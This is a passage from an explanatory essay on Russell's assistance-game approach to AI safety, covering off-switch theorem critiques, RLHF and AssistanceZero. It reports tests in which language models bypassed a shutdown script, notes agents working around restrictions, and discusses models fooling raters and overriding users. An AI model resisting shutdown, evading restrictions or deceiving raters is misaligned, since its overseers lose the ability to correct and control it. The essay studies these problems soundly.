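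Russell was also doubtful about testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. He said testing a powerful AI system would be much harder because the result depends on how the system affects the world as well as on what happens inside it. Pinker answered that the same complexity would make superintelligence hard to achieve. He also warned that exotic scenarios draw talented people away from work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

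The two disagreed less about the likely outcome than about the argument. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or find a way to make AI safe. But he thought this depended on researchers discussing how things could go wrong, as nuclear engineers do.

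In his October 2019 article, Russell had also answered critics who thought it too early to worry. Andrew Ng, who had worked with him on inverse reinforcement learning, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. He added that if astronomers found that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet humans still control what happens to chimpanzees.

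### Reviews of the book and its remedy

Most of the public argument was about the danger of superhuman AI rather than Russell's idea that machines should be uncertain about human preferences. Mitchell's reply did not discuss the idea, and LeCun, Zador and Pinker did not take it up when Russell raised it with them. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) listed all five of LeCun's reasons for not worrying but did not mention the idea. Bengio praised it briefly in the Facebook debate, saying he liked the thought of an AI system that acts conservatively when it might hurt people.

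Reviewers of Russell's book *Human Compatible* paid more attention to the remedy. Scott Alexander, who reviewed it for Slate Star Codex, valued it partly as proof that leading scientists now took AI safety seriously, and he thought the chapter answering sceptics was its highlight. He found Russell's technical work encouraging but explained one obstacle. Suppose a robot has good evidence that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values it at 80 cents only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered that her valuation might depend on the day could not learn this, while one that considered every possibility would learn only what she wanted at one minute of one day. Russell acknowledged that nobody had a working system that could solve this. Alexander's main complaint was that the chapter on misuses of AI made threats such as deepfakes sound worse than the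 evidence justified.

Quanta Magazine published a long article centred on Russell's remedy in January 2020. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that Russell's team had greatly clarified what researchers were aiming at. Bengio thought that, with more research, deep learning could put the approach into practice. The article also described early work on real robots, including a very simple case of learning preferences under uncertainty. Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin had a robot watch someone lay a table. After seeing a fork placed to the left of a plate, the robot could not tell whether forks always go to the left of plates or always go in that spot on the table. New algorithms let it work out the rule after a few demonstrations and estimate how uncertain it still was.

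Mitchell addressed Russell's remedy three years after her first reply, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). She doubted that methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which had helped machines play video games, could teach them ideas like kindness. Even truthfulness depends on context, because people sometimes want an assistant to withhold the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety. She also asked whose values a machine should learn.

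Russell answered that question in correspondence with Noema Magazine's editor, which Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*. He said that putting values into machines was exactly the mistake he wanted to avoid. He proposed instead that a machine learn a separate model of each person's preferences and treat its predictions as uncertain. If an action affected only people in China, the machine would follow their preferences. If it affected Chinese and American people who wanted different things, the machine would have to make trade-offs, as any human institution would. This answers the charge that Russell wants to impose his own values, but somebody still has to decide how the machine weighs one person's preferences against another's.

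Rohin Shah, a graduate student at CHAI when he reviewed the book, agreed with Russell that researchers should build machines to pursue human objectives instead of their own. But he thought powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs Russell expected. Russell said in 2020 that deep learning would stall unless researchers combined it with older ideas from AI. Shah's guess has held up better, because the language models behind the forecasts of 2026 came mainly from very large-scale learning.

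This matters for the remedy because a system that learns its behaviour may pursue something other than the objective its designers used to train it. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and it means that even a correct objective might not be enough. Shah also thought it would be extremely hard to model accurately how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. An uncertain machine might let people correct errors in that model as they appeared, but he was not sure this would be enough.

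## Does the promise of deference hold, and is AI built this way today?

A machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to accept her corrections only while it expects to learn from them. Critics of the off-switch result have looked for situations where that reason disappears.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

Ryan Carey's paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, summarised in Rohin Shah's newsletter, shows that a machine with a wrong belief about the human's reward may ignore an order to shut down. Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the machine's beliefs being right.

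Russell concedes that a machine with nothing left to learn will act on its average estimate. Such a machine has the same reason to disable its off switch as one with a fixed objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls this problem "fully updated deference."

Shah replies that this does harm only if the estimate is wrong. A machine that had correctly learned all it could would know that people do not want to be killed, and could safely act on what it knew. To guard against a wrong estimate, Russell requires that the machine give no possible preference a probability of zero. The machine could begin with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones whenever the simple ones failed to explain what people do. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and he does not see how it would handle changing preferences.

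Russell's rule also leaves a gap, because a hypothesis with a small probability can recover only if the evidence favours it, and a machine that misreads behaviour may treat good evidence as support for the wrong hypothesis. Even a machine that reads behaviour reasonably well may not correct itself in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) illustrate this with a toy building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

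A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to make one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. After two blocks, the shape she wants needs a block at the side. The other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes she builds as if she were alone. On that assumption, she would always choose the side if she wanted the first shape, and half the time if she wanted the other. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds in favour of the first shape.

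If the robot first gave her shape a probability of 20 per cent, it now gives it 33 per cent, so it still finishes the other shape. If she puts her block on top instead, she only confirms the robot's mistake. Whenever the robot's starting probability for her shape is below one third, no move she makes can stop it from building the wrong shape. The robot followed Russell's rule throughout, because it never ruled her shape out.

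Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have shown this by building upwards, so the robot treats a block placed at the side as evidence for the shape she does want. They prove that in a certain class of assistance games, one such move reveals the goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding that a robot does better to take people literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot responds more to what people do even when its model of them is inaccurate. They tested this on the block task, whereas Milli and Dragan used the recorded moves of real people, so a designer still has reason to be cautious.

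### When the machine mishears

Neth objects to the off-switch theorem on different grounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to one about free information, but that theorem holds only for a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a machine is sometimes better off, by its own standard, avoiding information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and a machine that allows any chance of updating wrongly should turn down free information in some situations.

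One could reply that nobody has to build machines that give extra weight to bad outcomes, but Neth answers that many people are risk-averse and may want the machines acting for them to be risk-averse too. Neth's objection shows that the off-switch theorem covers fewer machines than it seems to. It doesn't show how often a real machine would refuse to learn.

His other objection needs only an imperfect microphone. Return to the assistant that is 90 per cent confident its owner wants an expensive hotel, because it thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. If she wants the hotel, it is worth 45 to her on average. If she doesn't, it is worth −5. Now suppose the assistant mishears her answer with probability ε. If it asks and does what it hears, the result is worth

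0.9(1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is therefore better only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

The threshold is so low because she loses much more by missing a good hotel than by getting a bad one. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and the assistant hears "no". It should then put the chance that she really doesn't want the hotel at about 84 per cent. But a 16 per cent chance of gaining 45 outweighs an 84 per cent chance of losing 5, so booking is still worth nearly 3 on average. An assistant free to choose after hearing her answer would book the hotel anyway. Neth concludes that a machine can value the information in a person's answer without deferring to it.

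A machine can hear a person correctly and still be misled about what they want. Neth points out that people lie about their preferences, sometimes even to themselves, and that a machine with a realistic model of human psychology would take this into account.

Neth accepts that it can be rational for the assistant to overrule her, because a surprising "no" is quite likely to be a mistake if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Russell introduced uncertainty so that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs, designers have to specify those correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth imagines a machine that is confident in a plan to stop climate change, even though the plan would also turn the sky orange. The machine might go ahead without asking, and nobody could reverse the result.

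Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that something catastrophic may happen, especially if people can say how worried they are. The hotel calculation partly supports him. If an unwanted booking left the owner worse off by 405 on average instead of 5, asking would be the best choice at any error rate below 50 per cent. A machine that takes possible disasters seriously should therefore ask even if people often make mistakes. But it must already think a disaster is possible, and in Neth's example the machine is confident that its plan is good. Thorstad thinks a machine would ignore an emphatic warning only if it were badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Neth thinks we know too little about future machines to rely on that.

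Uncertainty still matters, though it guarantees less than Russell hoped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot must be uncertain to defer to someone who makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms this in a different model. Neth's example shows that uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference.

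### When the machine knows more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 paper that Russell co-wrote, drop that assumption. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works properly on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

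| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the user cannot tell which kind of code it has written. On version 1.0, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. When it asks, the user knows the code is modern, so she approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The four outcomes are 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best possible. The assistant runs code without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and its only objective is her payoff.

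She can avoid this if the assistant tells her which code it has written. She then makes the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always wait for her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either player can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. But they also show that the assistant may defer less with limited communication than with none, and that giving the human more information can also make it defer less. Limited communication is the case to worry about, because a very capable machine would often know more than it could explain to a person.

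In this example the user gains from the assistant's independence. But she also loses her chance to stop it, which is dangerous if its beliefs or objective are wrong.

Some researchers try to secure shutdown without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference above the machine's task. Carissa Cullen and colleagues build on *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, though Thorstad says this can greatly reduce performance. A further difficulty for Russell's approach is that machines will serve many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), another paper Russell co-authored, uses results from voting theory to show that people who want different things may gain by misrepresenting their preferences to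 the machine.

### How developers train today's systems

Developers do not generally build AI assistants as assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Russell, describes the usual method. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it to imitate good answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this last stage, people compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

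RLHF fits Russell's third principle, because information about preferences comes from human behaviour. It fits his second principle badly, because the language model learns to maximise one estimated reward, and the method doesn't train it to treat that estimate as uncertain. Unlike in an assistance game, the reward depends on what raters approve of, so a model can increase its reward by fooling them. Raters also usually judge one reply at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions, whose benefit comes only later in a conversation.

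Another problem, according to Benavoli and colleagues, is that raters generally have to choose one of the answers even when they cannot meaningfully compare them. If a rater chooses differently on different days, the machine will treat her choices as errors. According to the off-switch analysis, a machine has less reason to defer to someone who appears to make errors, so the way developers collect preferences could weaken deference.

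Thorstad describes tests of how systems trained in roughly this way respond to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

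Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. An assistance-game machine should handle this well, because it would treat the warning as evidence about what the user wanted. The models that resisted date from 2025, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

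### Attempts to build the alternative

Assistance games had rarely moved beyond theory because they are so hard to solve. The ones researchers had solved before 2025 mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues designed one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block placement or removal by either of them earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

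An assistant trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. It had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses at the same time. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

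Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go, then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next action. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7 per cent.

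The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant they had fine-tuned to imitate an expert human helper, a method similar to the training stage before RLHF. They trained and tested AssistanceZero with a more realistic simulated human, which was based on recordings of five people and could plan ahead. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house, and the imitator built about 3 per cent.

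After a practice round, real people then built the same house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero did several useful things it hadn't been specifically trained to do. For example, when it built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

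This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a complicated setting. It does not show that the approach beats RLHF, because the researchers did not run a full RLHF comparison. They explain that raters would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, which mean little in isolation. The study measured helpfulness, and the assistant had no off switch, so the results don't show whether it would let people turn it off. The assistant also trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, which gave it a good idea of what people might build, but nobody has a comparable collection of everything people value.

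Russell and his co-authors hope to replace RLHF with assistance games for training language models. In their outline, the assistant would hold a whole conversation with a simulated user without knowing the user's task at first. A second language model, which did know the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less to gain from merely persuading the user that it had succeeded. But if it could fool the judge, it would have the same incentive that RLHF creates to appear successful without completing the task.

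*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to existing language models without retraining them. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things a user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On a set of simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a system fine-tuned to ask questions using other researchers' method, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification the more they reasoned, which suggests that better reasoning alone will not produce the habit of checking with people that Russell wants. However, the users were language models,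 and the tasks tested when to ask, which is easier to get right than when to stop.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, study a person and an assistant who must learn to work together over many rounds. They give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee that, over time, the pair's average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false.

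Their guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the payoff after every round, which a real assistant usually could not do. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. The researchers prove that learning faces fundamental limits once preferences can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.
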